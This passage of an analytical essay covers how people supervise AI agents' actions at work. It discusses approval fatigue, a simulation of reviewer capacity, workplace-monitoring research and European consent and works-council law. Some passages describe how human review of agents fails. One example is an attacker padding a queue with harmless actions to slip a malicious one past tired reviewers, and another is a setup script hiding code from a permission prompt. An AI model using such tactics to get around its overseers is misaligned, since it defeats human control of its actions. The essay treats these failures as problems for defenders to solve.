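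That position paper draws on decades of research into automation, much of it from before AI agents existed. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the most direct test with a coding agent. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company and had them work with the agent in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. In each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it.

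Testers who saw the command early in a session blocked it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who had already answered 50 or more requests. Fatigue could explain this drop, but part of it may be because people who click quickly reach their fiftieth request sooner. Load is also only part of the problem, because most testers missed the command even when they were fresh.

Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, because the study supported its decision to replace most permission requests with "auto mode", in which a separate classifier program blocks actions it classes as too risky. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were also working on somebody else's project and would have lost nothing in a disaster, so developers may well be more careful with their own files.

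According to Anthropic, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests in ordinary use. Most of these requests are probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't by itself prove carelessness. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code submits for approval. Plans may be wrong more often than single commands, but people probably also think harder about a question when the answer affects what they will get and when they don't have to answer it many times a day.

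Wu and colleagues found a similar split within individual developers. They asked about seven kinds of action, such as running destructive commands and reading secret files, and 64% of the developers said they often approved at least one kind without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code, the figure was still 61%. An agent's code stays in the project, where colleagues can see and criticise it, but a command may leave no trace there. The multitask model would predict this split, with more effort going to the more visible part of the work, but the survey did not test this explanation.

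Knowing about the risks of agents didn't seem to make developers more careful. Of those who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents, 70% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers whose software could cause physical harm if it failed also reported more unexamined approvals for six of the seven kinds of action. The developers were describing their own habits, and the sample wasn't representative of all developers. Still, the results suggest that training on the risks would not be enough.

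Some oversight failures come from the approval requests themselves. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, including accidents and weaknesses demonstrated by researchers. Gaps in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request didn't show what the command would do. (A few reports fall into both groups.) One prompt asked permission to run an ordinary-looking setup script but didn't reveal the code hidden inside, so a reviewer would have learned nothing more by studying the request for longer. People are more likely to report serious failures than uneventful use, so these figures don't measure how often review fails.

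Users also change how they supervise as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic's finding that new users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. Wu and colleagues cite the same research as showing that experienced users approve automatically more often but also interrupt the agent more often. The Decoder describes the rise in interruptions as modest. A developer who lets the agent run and stops it once, just before it deletes the wrong folder, has overseen it well, but a count of approvals would show that developer doing nothing.

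### A simulation of a tired reviewer

If tired people review badly, sending them more to review could make a system less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) explores this with a simulation. Turan collected 125 actions that a coding agent might take, labelled 83 of them as dangerous enough to need approval or blocking, and deliberately included many hard cases. A program gives each action a risk score. Actions that score below a threshold go ahead, and the rest go to a simulated reviewer.

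The reviewer's reliability, r, is the chance of catching a dangerous action. It depends on ℓ, the number of reviews so far, and on C, the reviewer's capacity:

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches everything for the first 25 reviews. Reliability then falls by two percentage points with each review until it reaches 20% at the 65th, where it stays. Turan tried different thresholds to see which let the fewest dangerous actions through.

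| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At a capacity of 25, escalating everything lets through 57% of the dangerous actions, compared with 42% at the best setting. Escalating too little also lets dangerous actions through, because the program allows them without asking anyone. The best setting still sends well over half of the actions to a person, so these results don't support letting agents act without human review.

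Turan assumed that reviewers tire and tested no human reviewers, so the result follows largely from the formula. If the dangerous actions were spread evenly through the 125, the formula alone would give a failure rate of about 52% with everything escalated. Turan acknowledges this and proposes a study with real people. The simulation usefully shows what follows if reviewers tire in roughly this way. Evidence from Anthropic's testers suggests that reviewers do tire, and also that it is much too optimistic to assume a fresh reviewer is perfect.

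The labels are uncertain too, because they are Turan's own judgements. When Turan had a language model play three kinds of reviewer and label the 125 actions, the pragmatic reviewer called 87 safe and the cautious one 45. An office that scored reviewers on how often they refused actions would therefore partly be measuring their temperament.

Someone could also exploit reviewers' fatigue. In another simulation, an attacker hides one malicious action among harmless ones. If the system escalates 88% of routine actions, 50 harmless ones are enough to give the attack a 40% chance of success. If it escalates 26%, the attack fails until the attacker has added about 100. At the claims office, a fraudster might submit many trivial claims before the fraudulent one, and a reviewer with an approval target would have an extra reason to hurry through them.

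### Measuring load without scoring people

Someone has to count cases to protect staff. If tired reviewers miss dangerous actions, the head of claims needs to know that Arkwright has 90 cases today, and an employer may reasonably argue that this requires counts per person. But counting the cases in the queue shows whether there is too much work for the people available, without ranking any of them.

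The policy that sounds safest, in which the agents escalate all 12,000 of their daily actions, would give each of the 40 employees 300 actions to review. In an eight-hour day with no breaks or other work, that leaves 1.6 minutes per action. A person can read about 400 words in that time, which may be enough for a plumber's invoice but not for a disputed claim with a year of letters.

By Turan's formula, which gives a rough estimate, a reviewer with a capacity of 25 who handles 300 actions catches about 32% of the bad ones. Under the office's present rules, each person gets an average of 7.5 escalations and, by the same formula, catches every bad action among them, but no one sees the other 11,700 actions. The present rules therefore catch more bad actions only if they send more than about a third of them to a person. Rules that escalate large payments, new bank details and customers who share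 a surname might well do that, but the office should test them by having someone check a random sample of the actions that weren't escalated.

The office can then set a limit for the queue:

daily limit = reviewers on duty × minutes each can spare ÷ minutes for a careful review

If all 40 employees can spare an hour a day, and a careful review takes four minutes, they can review at most 40 × 60 ÷ 4 = 600 cases a day. The present 300 are well within that limit. If ten people are ill, the limit falls to 450. The calculation requires the number of people on duty and the number of cases waiting, but not how many cases each person has decided.

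The office shouldn't base the four minutes on the live log, because reviewers may already be working too fast. It could give a few volunteers old claims with planted errors and find the point at which more time stops revealing more errors. Complicated claims would need a longer allowance than claims for burst pipes.

When the queue reaches its limit, the agents should stop starting new tasks that are likely to need approval. The head of claims can then bring in more reviewers, or find out whether a badly written rule is escalating harmless actions. Customers may have to wait longer for their money, which is a real drawback, and managers will be tempted to avoid it by letting the oldest cases through automatically, but then the limit would cause those cases to skip review.

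A limit for the whole queue wouldn't have protected Arkwright on 12 November. The office's total may have been normal that day, but Arkwright's 90 cases would have taken six hours at four minutes each. The software that assigns cases can prevent this with a personal cap. If the cap is 25, it gives Arkwright 25 cases and either sends the other 65 to colleagues or leaves them in the queue, where the head of claims will see them. It has to keep a count for Arkwright's account during the day, but it can show that count only to Arkwright and delete it overnight.

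The head of claims may still worry that somebody is approving payments without reading them. Individual approval times are a poor way to find out, since 11 seconds can be enough for a simple claim. It is better to have a second person recheck a random sample of the month's 6,000 approvals. If the recheck finds a bad one, the office can trace it to the reviewer and ask what happened. Repeated samples will eventually identify someone who often approves bad payments, without making careful colleagues explain why they are slow.

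The office can also ask people fewer questions. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds back an agent's changes until the user reviews them together at the end. During the work, it prompts the user only about access to sensitive files. On 112 routine tasks, it needed fewer interruptions than the usual method and was just as successful. A claims office can't hold back a payment once the bank has sent it, but an agent could prepare a batch of payments for a reviewer to compare before any money moves. The reviewer might then more easily notice two payments on one claim or a payment to an unfamiliar account.

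Mitchell and colleagues recommend that employers rotate reviewers and teach them to recognise the signs of fatigue. Passi and Singh want employers to assign oversight only to people who have the time, training and authority for it. Both suggestions cost money, and agents appeal to employers partly because they save money. An employer that won't pay for reviewing time can still give its agents fewer tasks.

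Holmstrom and Milgrom found that employers do best to put easily measured tasks into one job and hard-to-measure tasks into another. The office could also follow that advice by keeping reviewing separate from work that it rewards by volume. But Pike's tasks produce Arkwright's escalations, so if Pike gets credit for every claim the agents handle, Arkwright's queue will grow even though nobody is counting Arkwright's approvals. The limit on the queue would have to apply to Pike's new tasks as well.

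Counting the queue works better in some offices than in others. In an office with a single reviewer, the queue count also measures that person's work. In a large office, a manager can still turn the limit into a target by asking everyone to clear the queue by five o'clock. If the head of claims gets a bonus for short queues, the 40 reviewers will soon feel pressure to shorten the queue, which they can do fastest by deciding claims without reading them.

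## How monitoring changes the people who supervise agents

On average, monitored people do no better work than unmonitored people and are slightly more stressed, according to research since the 1980s, mostly in call centres and laboratories. This weakens the argument an employer might make that reviewers will check more carefully if they know someone is watching. But some kinds of monitoring have improved behaviour, and people check a machine's advice more carefully when they expect to explain how accurate they were. Hardly any of these studies involved AI agents, so applying them to Arkwright's approvals takes some guesswork.

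### The average effect

*The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) combines the results of 63 studies of monitoring by cameras, call recordings, software and similar methods. It reports each result as a correlation, where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.

| Outcome | Samples | People | Correlation with monitoring | 95% confidence interval |
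|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job satisfaction | 16 | 3,258 | −0.10 | −0.16 to −0.04 |
| Stress | 34 | 8,194 | 0.11 | 0.05 to 0.17 |
| Performance | 32 | 9,497 | −0.01 | −0.06 to 0.03 |
| Rule-breaking, slacking and similar behaviour | 11 | 2,815 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.16 |

These effects are small. Suppose the claims office monitored 20 of its 40 employees. A correlation of 0.11 would mean that about 11 of the monitored employees and 9 of the others had more stress than the typical employee.

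The result for performance matters most here, because the usual reason for monitoring people is to improve their work. Siegel and colleagues also looked at quality and quantity separately and found that each had a correlation of −0.01 with monitoring. Monitoring therefore doesn't seem to make people more careful in general, or faster.

*A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2022) used 94 samples and found no evidence that monitoring improves performance. It also found that monitoring, whatever its form, raises stress. Workers had better attitudes when employers monitored them openly and less invasively.

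An early draft of that research, *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020), showed more benefit from monitoring. Across 73 samples, monitoring had a correlation of 0.11 with performance of people's main tasks. The correlation was 0.20 when the purpose was safety or administration, and −0.05 when the employer gave no purpose. That difference would favour an office that keeps its log for accountability, but the two confidence intervals overlap, and the published version no longer showed an overall benefit. Siegel and colleagues also found no clear difference between purposes. Giving reviewers a good reason for the log is still decent, but the head of claims has little evidence that it will make them check more carefully.

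Dashboards that give workers feedback may be worse for them than logs that don't. Monitoring had a correlation with stress of 0.27 when the system gave workers feedback and −0.02 when it didn't. Job satisfaction was also lower with feedback. But the comparison is between different studies, and workplaces that give constant feedback may be stressful for other reasons.

Half of the studies that Siegel and colleagues used date from 2009 or earlier, and field research on monitoring has concentrated on call centres, where the work is highly standardised. Many of the field studies also can't separate cause from effect, since an employer may start monitoring people because they were already breaking rules. An average near zero can also result from gains in some workplaces offsetting losses in others.

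### Whether monitored people feel responsible

Chase Thiel and colleagues think monitoring can make people feel less responsible for what they do. In the first of two studies described in their 2022 Harvard Business Review article, they surveyed more than 100 employees in the US. Those who were monitored were more likely to report taking unapproved breaks, ignoring instructions and working slowly on purpose. EQ Consultants reproduces the full article as *Monitoring employees makes them more likely to break rules*.

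That could simply mean that employers monitor difficult staff, so the researchers ran an experiment with another 200 employees. They gave everyone the same tasks, told half that they were under electronic surveillance, and then gave everyone a chance to cheat. The people who thought they were under surveillance cheated more and were more likely to say that whoever was watching them was responsible for their behaviour.

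The loss of responsibility was smaller when people felt their employer treated them fairly. But cheating on a short task is very different from approving a doubtful payment, where a customer could lose money and Arkwright could lose a job. Thiel's work also doesn't independently support the rule-breaking result in the table, because Siegel and colleagues included it in their total.

If the finding extends to agents, it would add to a problem reviewers already have. Arkwright might assume that the agent has checked the claim and that the monitoring software will flag any problem with the approval. Arkwright could then skip opening the file, even if neither belief is very strong.

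### Monitoring that worked

The best evidence for monitoring comes from restaurants. *Cleaning House* (Pierce, Snow and McAfee, 2013) studied 392 restaurants in 38 US states that installed software to catch waiters stealing. One common trick was to pocket a customer's cash and then cancel the sale. The supplier's team installed the software on its own schedule, so a restaurant's start date did not depend on how much its staff stole. The researchers could therefore compare restaurants that already had the software with those still waiting for it.

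Detectable theft fell by 22%, or $24 a week per restaurant, and revenue rose by about 7%, or $2,975 a week. Tips also rose slightly as a share of the bill, which suggests better service. Most of the change came from the same waiters behaving differently, and managers seem to have rarely fired anyone over an alert.

The restaurants differed from both Thiel's experiment and a ranking of reviewers in several ways, which may explain why their results seem to contradict Thiel's. The software looked only for theft, which everybody recognised as wrong. Managers got a weekly report of only the most blatant cases, so an honest waiter who had a slow day didn't appear in it. Tips already rewarded the rest of the job, so a waiter who could no longer steal had a good reason to sell more drinks and be nicer to customers.

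That last point fits Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, in which people shift effort to whatever still pays. A reviewer gets no tips for spotting a wrong address, so stopping one bad habit wouldn't necessarily lead to more checking. The size of the revenue gain also leaves some doubt about its cause. Some of it may come from a drop in theft that the software couldn't identify, and the published version, *Cleaning House* (Pierce, Snow and McAfee, 2015), considers whether waiters worked harder because they felt more closely watched in general.

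Research in call centres gives some support for checking quality often. In the first of two field studies in *The Invisible Eye?* (Bhave, 2014), employees handled calls better when their performance was assessed more frequently. The study doesn't prove that the assessments caused the improvement, but it looked at how well employees dealt with callers, which is closer to rechecking a sample of approvals than to counting them.

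Staats, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *Motivating Process Compliance Through Individual Electronic Monitoring*, studied hospital systems that recorded whether individual staff washed their hands. Compliance rose a lot at first and then gradually declined. Where monitoring stopped, compliance fell below its level before monitoring began. Perhaps staff had stopped seeing clean hands as their own responsibility, which would fit Thiel's explanation, but the data can't show what they were thinking.

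The claims office could copy the restaurants by having software report any reviewer who approves a payment to their own bank account. Approving such a payment is rare, plainly wrong and easy to define, like stealing from the till and unlike giving a claim too little thought.

### What people expect to explain

Being watched is different from expecting to explain oneself. Psychologists have studied how that expectation affects people who work with automated advice, though mostly in simulated cockpits.

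*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment with 80 students on a simplified flight simulator. The students had to respond to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half of the students had a computer aid that showed when to respond and what to do. The aid gave no prompt for six of the events and the wrong instruction for another six.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events that it failed to mention, compared with 0.18 for students without it. They also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, even though they knew that their other instruments were always accurate. Yet they underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing that its instructions were right about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%. The aid did help overall, as students with it responded correctly to an average of 88.67 events, compared with 83.68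 for the rest.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick then tested a remedy in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000). They told some students that they would have to explain their performance afterwards, either overall or on one measure. Students who expected to answer for their overall performance or their accuracy made fewer mistakes of both kinds. Those who expected to answer for their speed, or for a separate task of keeping a moving target in line, didn't get the same benefit.

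This is probably the most useful result for supervising agents. It suggests that telling Arkwright "we may ask you why you approved this" could improve checking, while "we look at your approval times" would not, even though both rely on the same log entry. The result still needs testing with office workers and real agents, because a student in an hour-long session isn't in the same position as someone who reviews payments every day.

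An employer may not be able to make people feel responsible just by telling them they are. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues told some professional pilots that they would be held accountable for their performance in a simulator, and found that this made no significant difference. But pilots who said they felt accountable, whatever the researchers had told them, were more likely to check the automation against other instruments and made fewer errors. The researchers made this second comparison after the main test had found no significant difference, and conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check.

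There is little other evidence. Wilkins notes, in a thesis on the subject, that there is little research on accountability in work with automation.

### Judging the decision or the result

An office that asks for explanations has to decide what counts as a good one. It could judge Arkwright by the outcome (whether the payment went to the right customer) or by the process (whether Arkwright looked at the right information and drew a sensible conclusion). These judgments can differ, because a payment can reach the right customer by luck after an 11-second approval, or go to the wrong one despite a careful check.

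Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the research in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999) and favoured holding people accountable for how they decide. They concluded that people think most carefully when they know beforehand that they will have to explain themselves to someone who is well informed, cares about accuracy and is interested in how they decided. It also helps if they don't know what that person wants to hear. If the head of claims keeps saying that customers are waiting too long, reviewers know what the head wants to hear and are likely to approve.

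A later experiment by Welton Chang and colleagues, *Accountability and Adaptive Performance Under Uncertainty* (2017), complicates this. More than 1,000 people forecast world events for ten months. Forecasters who answered for their results became more accurate than those who answered for their methods, and the gap grew over time. Those who answered for their methods were better at sharing knowledge that helped others. Forecasters who answered for both showed some of each benefit.

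Forecasters could learn from their results because they eventually found out what had happened. Reviewers often don't find out, and each sees too few wrong payments for a personal score to mean much. It therefore makes sense to judge individual reviewers mainly by process and the office by outcomes.

Reviewers can also follow a process just for show. If the office treats opening the file as proof of care, a reviewer can open it for a minute without reading it, and the log will show the same thing as if they had read it. A colleague will learn more by asking Arkwright to talk through a few recent approvals, especially if most of those payments were correct, because then being asked isn't an accusation.

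### Hidden mistakes and defensive decisions

These choices matter more as supervision takes up more of people's work. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August, interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. People in that position have to choose what to read, and nobody can tell from a log whether they chose well. Ethical Systems' *Workplace Surveillance* cites earlier research suggesting that giving staff this kind of freedom is unlikely to bring the trust and good conduct it otherwise would if employers also put them under surveillance.

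An office also relies on people to volunteer much of what it needs to know about its agents. The log records a payment that Arkwright approved, but not that Arkwright almost approved another by mistake because two surnames matched. If Arkwright expects trouble for mentioning it, the operations manager won't hear about the confusing screen until a customer loses money.

In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), Amy Edmondson compared eight hospital wards and found that those with better-rated nurse managers had more recorded medication errors. She concluded that nurses on those wards were more willing to report errors. The sample is very small, but it shows why an owner with many reported agent errors may be running the most honest team. Airlines protect pilots' safety data for similar reasons.

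People who fear blame may also make decisions that are easy to defend. David Studdert and colleagues (2005) surveyed 824 doctors in high-risk specialties in Pennsylvania during a malpractice insurance crisis, and 93% said they practised defensive medicine, such as ordering unnecessary tests. That figure may be high because the doctors were describing their own behaviour at a time when they had reason to complain.

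If this extends to agents, nervous reviewers may refuse more payments or pass them to a manager, depending on which mistakes get noticed. A customer whose valid claim Arkwright refuses will complain within days, but one who is overpaid may never mention it, so closely monitored reviewers may protect themselves by approving claims. In software, they may refuse instead, because a deleted database attracts more attention than a delayed task.

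### What employees do in response

Evidence from workplaces that use AI is recent and mostly anecdotal. For *Working with AI* (November 2026), three Anthropic economists interviewed 66 people at 58 of the company's US business customers. *Can My Boss See This?* (Heil, 2026) recounts what they heard about monitoring. One supervisor began each day with an AI report on the output and error rate of every member of a 12-person team that extracts data from documents. If someone had slowed down, the supervisor could ask, "Okay, what happened this hour?"

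This report at least includes errors, although someone who took an hour over a badly scanned contract would still have to explain the delay.

At another firm, an agent scored customer-service conversations on dozens of points and put the results on a dashboard. The scores came from a two-year-old model, and managers didn't take them seriously. Such scores may worry staff without helping managers. One executive spoke of a "panopticon effect", after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which inmates never know whether a guard is watching.

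Under30CEO's *AI Adoption Is Driving Output, Not Layoffs, Anthropic Study Finds* mentions a company that tried to double its expert reviewers' output with an automated approval process. The reviewers resisted, and the company's leaders considered offering them gift cards. TechRadar's *The underlying approach was to shift people’s jobs toward the tasks* reports the economists' finding that automation imposed from above raised fears of surveillance and met resistance from the experts it depended on. Companies sometimes ended up with fragile automations or abandoned them.

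Others kept quiet about the time they saved. Qubit's *Nem rúgnak ki, csak nem vesznek fel* (2026), a Hungarian account of the same research, describes a manager who complained that employees were using the ten hours a week they saved with AI to walk their dogs. Employees who expect saved hours to bring higher targets have an obvious reason not to mention them. If they stay silent, the manager also can't find out which tasks the agents do well or whether anybody is checking their work.

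The interviews can't show how common any of this is, because everyone interviewed worked for an Anthropic customer and the sample didn't include companies that had tried Claude and given it up. Anthropic has a commercial interest in good news about AI at work, which makes the unflattering findings a little more believable.

Larger surveys show that many people hide their use of AI, but they don't show that monitoring is the reason. A 2025 study by the University of Melbourne and KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Of the employees who used AI at work, 57% said they had hidden it and presented the results as their own. Almost half said they had broken their employer's rules on AI, for example by putting company information into a public tool. When Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question 1,250 professionals in 2025, many described a stigma attached to using AI at work.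 People may also use an unapproved tool because it is better than the one their employer bought.

Even so, monitoring gives them one more reason to do it, and that weakens accountability. Suppose Pike doesn't want the office counting requests to agent 7, and pastes a disputed claim into an agent on a personal account instead. That agent confuses two customers, Pike copies its answer into the claim file, and the office pays the wrong one. The office's log will show Pike's entry and the payment, but not the agent that made the mistake, what it read or what it was told to do. Pike could explain all of it, but would first have to admit to breaking the rules.

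## Consent, notice and consultation

Pike used a personal account to stay out of the office's log. To prevent this, an insurer might ask all 40 employees to sign a form consenting to the logging. Their consent would probably be invalid under European law, but the office can log its AI agents without it. Employees have other ways to influence the logging, ranging from a right to know about it to a works council's power to delay it until the council and the employer agree on terms.

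### What makes consent valid

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main privacy law, and Britain kept a similar version after leaving the EU. The GDPR defines consent as a freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous sign of what a person wants. The person must be able to withdraw consent at any time, as easily as they gave it.

Consent is informed if Arkwright knows what the log contains, who will use it and why. A notice about "agent activity logging" wouldn't be enough, because few people would guess that the log includes how many seconds they take to approve a payment. The office could fix this by showing Arkwright a real log entry with Arkwright's name in it.

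Consent is specific if it covers a stated purpose. If Arkwright agrees to a log for tracing wrong payments, the office can't treat that as agreement to rank reviewers. Blanket agreements tend to fail this test. Biometric Update's *Meta tracks employee keystroke data for agentic AI model training* reports that Meta's employees agree to monitoring of their work devices when they join. Someone who joined in 2019 is unlikely to have had AI agents in mind when they agreed.

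Consent is free if Arkwright can refuse without suffering for it. This is the hardest condition to meet at work.

The right to withdraw consent causes a different problem, even with a well-meaning employer. If the log depended on consent, people could remove themselves from the record the office uses to find out who answers for an action. Suppose Arkwright approved a payment to the wrong customer on Thursday and withdrew consent on Friday. Thursday's logging would still have been lawful, but the office would need another legal ground to keep the entry. If it had one, it wouldn't have needed Arkwright's consent in the first place.

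### Whether an employee can refuse

The Article 29 Working Party, then the joint body of the EU's data protection regulators, concluded in *Opinion 2/2017 on data processing at work* that employees are almost never able to give, refuse or withdraw consent freely. Its successor, the European Data Protection Board, took the same view in *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent*.

Employees can feel pressure to consent even when nobody threatens them. An employer decides who is dismissed, who gets promoted and who works on Christmas Eve, so Arkwright may wonder whether a refusal will come up in the next round of redundancies. The head of claims may sincerely promise that it won't, but Arkwright can't check. A signature therefore shows that Arkwright preferred signing to the risk of refusing, which is weak evidence that Arkwright wanted the logging.

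Leaving a job is a drastic way to refuse a log, and few people can do it, although a sought-after engineer can refuse and find another job.

Employees can safely refuse consent if the employer offers a real alternative. The Board gives the example of a film crew that wants to shoot in part of an office. The employer asks the people who sit there for consent and gives anyone who declines an equivalent desk elsewhere until filming ends. The consent is valid because nobody loses anything by refusing.

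Similarly, Section 26 of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act treats consent as more likely to be free if the employee gains an advantage from it, or if the employer and employee want the same thing. The advantage test is a bit awkward, because if an employer offers a £50 bonus for consenting, an employee who refuses ends up £50 worse off than one who agrees.

The claims office could rely on consent for its test of how long a careful review takes, because the test needs only a few volunteers and everyone else can work as normal. If someone outside the department handles sign-up, the head of claims need never learn who declined. TechTarget's *Meta's AI training with keystrokes* quotes a technology executive who calls an opt-in programme ideal but warns that the people who opt in may not be typical. The claims volunteers might be unusually quick readers, so the office should allow reviewers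 a little more time than the volunteers need.

Consent can therefore work for extras like this test, but not for the main log, because nobody can offer Arkwright an equivalent job in which approvals aren't recorded.

Another weakness of individual consent is that one person's data can affect others. In Wolters Kluwer's *Crossroads of Labour Law and Data Protection* (2026), the legal scholar Marta Otto points out that employers combine workers' data into benchmarks that they apply to everybody. If 25 of the 40 employees agreed to let the office time them, the office could calculate a normal approval time and hold the other 15 to it. Elena Gramano, another contributor, argues that data protection law tends to treat such collective problems as individual ones.

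### What replaces consent

Besides consent, the GDPR has five legal bases for using personal data. An agent log would usually rely on "legitimate interests", which means the employer must have a real interest, the logging must be necessary for it, and the employees' interests must not outweigh it. Keeping a short entry to trace a misdirected payment should pass this test fairly easily, but timing all 6,000 approvals in a month would be much harder to justify. An insurer may also be able to rely on a second basis, legal obligation, if the law requires it to keep records of its payments.

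The balance could shift if the EU adopts the proposed Article 88c, which Wolters Kluwer discusses. The article would recognise developing and operating AI as a potential legitimate interest, subject to safeguards.

A legal basis protects workers only if someone can question it. The main ways of doing so differ a great deal in strength.

| Mechanism | What a worker can do with it | Can it stop the logging? |
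|---|---|---|
| Legal basis other than consent | Ask the employer to name and justify it; complain to a regulator | Only if a regulator or court rejects the justification |
| Notice | Learn what the employer records and why | No |
| Individual objection | Make the employer justify the logging in the worker's own case | Sometimes, for that worker |
| Consultation | Comment through representatives before the employer decides | No, but a court may delay a launch if the employer skips it |
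| Co-determination | Negotiate terms through a works council | Yes, until the council agrees or a conciliation committee decides |

Under the GDPR, a notice must state the purpose, the legal basis, the recipients of the data and how long the employer will keep it. Workers can also request a copy of their own data. RTÉ's *Why every click you make at work* recommends asking for the written monitoring policy and the data protection impact assessment, in which the employer weighs the risks beforehand. If the employer refuses or evades a request, the worker can use that as evidence in a complaint.

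An objection has to relate to the worker's particular situation. Suppose Arkwright has dyslexia and takes longer than colleagues to read a file. Arkwright could object to having approvals timed, and the office would have to stop timing them unless it had compelling reasons or needed the data for a legal claim. The office probably wouldn't have a compelling reason to time Arkwright, but it would have one to record who approved £1,840, so an objection to that part of the log would probably fail.

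Consultation may come too late to affect the employer's decision. In *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, Aloisi and De Stefano (2026) argue that workers have no real influence if they hear about a system shortly before the employer installs it. They want unions to bargain over whether to introduce a system and how to design it, and they want the EU's planned Quality Jobs Act to set minimum rights.

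Courts can make an employer wait until it has consulted staff. In February 2025 a judge in Nanterre, near Paris, suspended a company's pilot of several AI tools until its staff committee had finished giving its opinion. The company called the pilot an experiment, but the judge found that employees were already using the tools. The ruling gave the committee time to be heard, but the company could still go ahead afterwards whatever the committee thought.

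### Germany's rule on technical devices

Co-determination is a works council's legal right to agree to or block certain employer measures. Employees can elect a council in any German workplace with at least five permanent staff, but most people in the private sector work in places without one.

Section 87(1) no. 6 of the Works Constitution Act gives the council this right over the introduction and use of technical devices "designed to monitor the behaviour or performance of the employees". Since the 1970s, the Federal Labour Court has applied the rule to any device that is objectively capable of monitoring people, whatever the employer intends. An employer therefore can't avoid the rule by saying that it never meant to monitor anyone, as a literal reading would allow.

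The court has applied the test very broadly. In 2016 it covered a company's Facebook page, because visitors could post complaints about particular employees. In 2018 it covered ordinary spreadsheet software that an employer used to record attendance, and the court rejected the idea that some monitoring is too trivial to count. In 2024 it covered a clothing retailer's headsets, which let managers listen to staff conversations, even though nobody recorded them. Data about a small group can also meet the test if pressure on the group reaches its members.

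If the employer and the council can't agree, either can take the dispute to a conciliation committee. Each side appoints the same number of members, an impartial chair has the deciding vote, and the committee's decision replaces an agreement, so the council can't block a system indefinitely by refusing to sign. But if the employer switches the system on without an agreement or a decision, the council can ask a court to order the employer to switch it off. Since 2021 the law has also treated an outside expert as necessary whenever a council has to assess AI, and the employer pays for the expert.

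### The Hamburg ruling on ChatGPT

In January 2024 the Hamburg Labour Court considered a case about a company that had allowed its staff to use ChatGPT at work and published guidelines for its use. Employees used ChatGPT through a web browser, with accounts they set up and paid for themselves. The group works council asked for an urgent order requiring the company to block access and withdraw the guidelines.

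The court refused the council's request. It assumed that OpenAI recorded how people used ChatGPT, but the employer couldn't see those records, so any pressure from the monitoring didn't come from the employer. The browser could also record what people did, but the council already had an agreement covering browsers. The guidelines' requirement that employees label work done with AI didn't help the council either, because the employer would learn about it from the employee, not from a technical device.

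This ruling came from a court of first instance on an urgent application, so it doesn't bind other courts. The reasoning is also narrow, because it depends on who can see the data. If the same company bought business accounts with an administrator's dashboard showing each user's activity, the main reason it won would no longer apply.

A log like the claims office's would therefore almost certainly need the works council's agreement in Germany, because it includes names, times and approvals, and the employer can search it. Under the Federal Labour Court's test, it wouldn't matter that the log is only meant for tracing mistakes.

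The Hamburg ruling also gives employers an incentive to let staff use private accounts, because an employer can avoid co-determination if it can't see into them. Relying on private accounts would bring back the problem with Pike's personal account. Negotiating with the council takes longer, but it gives the office a log it can use.

### What a works council can't sign away

An agreement with the works council doesn't make every kind of monitoring lawful. In 2017 the Federal Labour Court decided a case that closely resembles the claims office. An insurer wanted continuous statistics on how much work each claims handler got through, and the court struck down the scheme even though a conciliation committee had approved it. Measuring most of what people did throughout their working hours put them under constant surveillance, and the insurer's interest in comparing workloads didn't justify this.

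That case concerned counts of completed work rather than a record for tracing a particular payment. It is about as close as a court has come to distinguishing throughput metrics from attribution, although the judges based their decision on employees' personality rights and didn't use those terms.

The European Court of Justice ruled in December 2024 that agreements with works councils must meet the GDPR's requirements in full, and that courts can check whether they do. A German company had tested Workday, a cloud system for personnel data, under an agreement that allowed it to transfer certain data to its parent company. It also transferred data the agreement did not cover, including an employee's salary, home address and tax number. In May 2025 the Federal Labour Court awarded the employee €200. The case shows that an individual can enforce an agreement that lists precisely which data may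 be transferred.

### Meta's Model Capability Initiative

On 21 April 2026 Meta told its US staff that it was installing software on their work computers to record mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes, with occasional snapshots of the screen. It called the software the Model Capability Initiative, or MCI. The stated purpose, according to Profit's *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026), a Reuters report, was to give Meta's AI models examples of people doing ordinary computer tasks that the models were poor at, such as choosing from dropdown menus. A spokesperson said Meta would use the data only to train models, not to assess performance.

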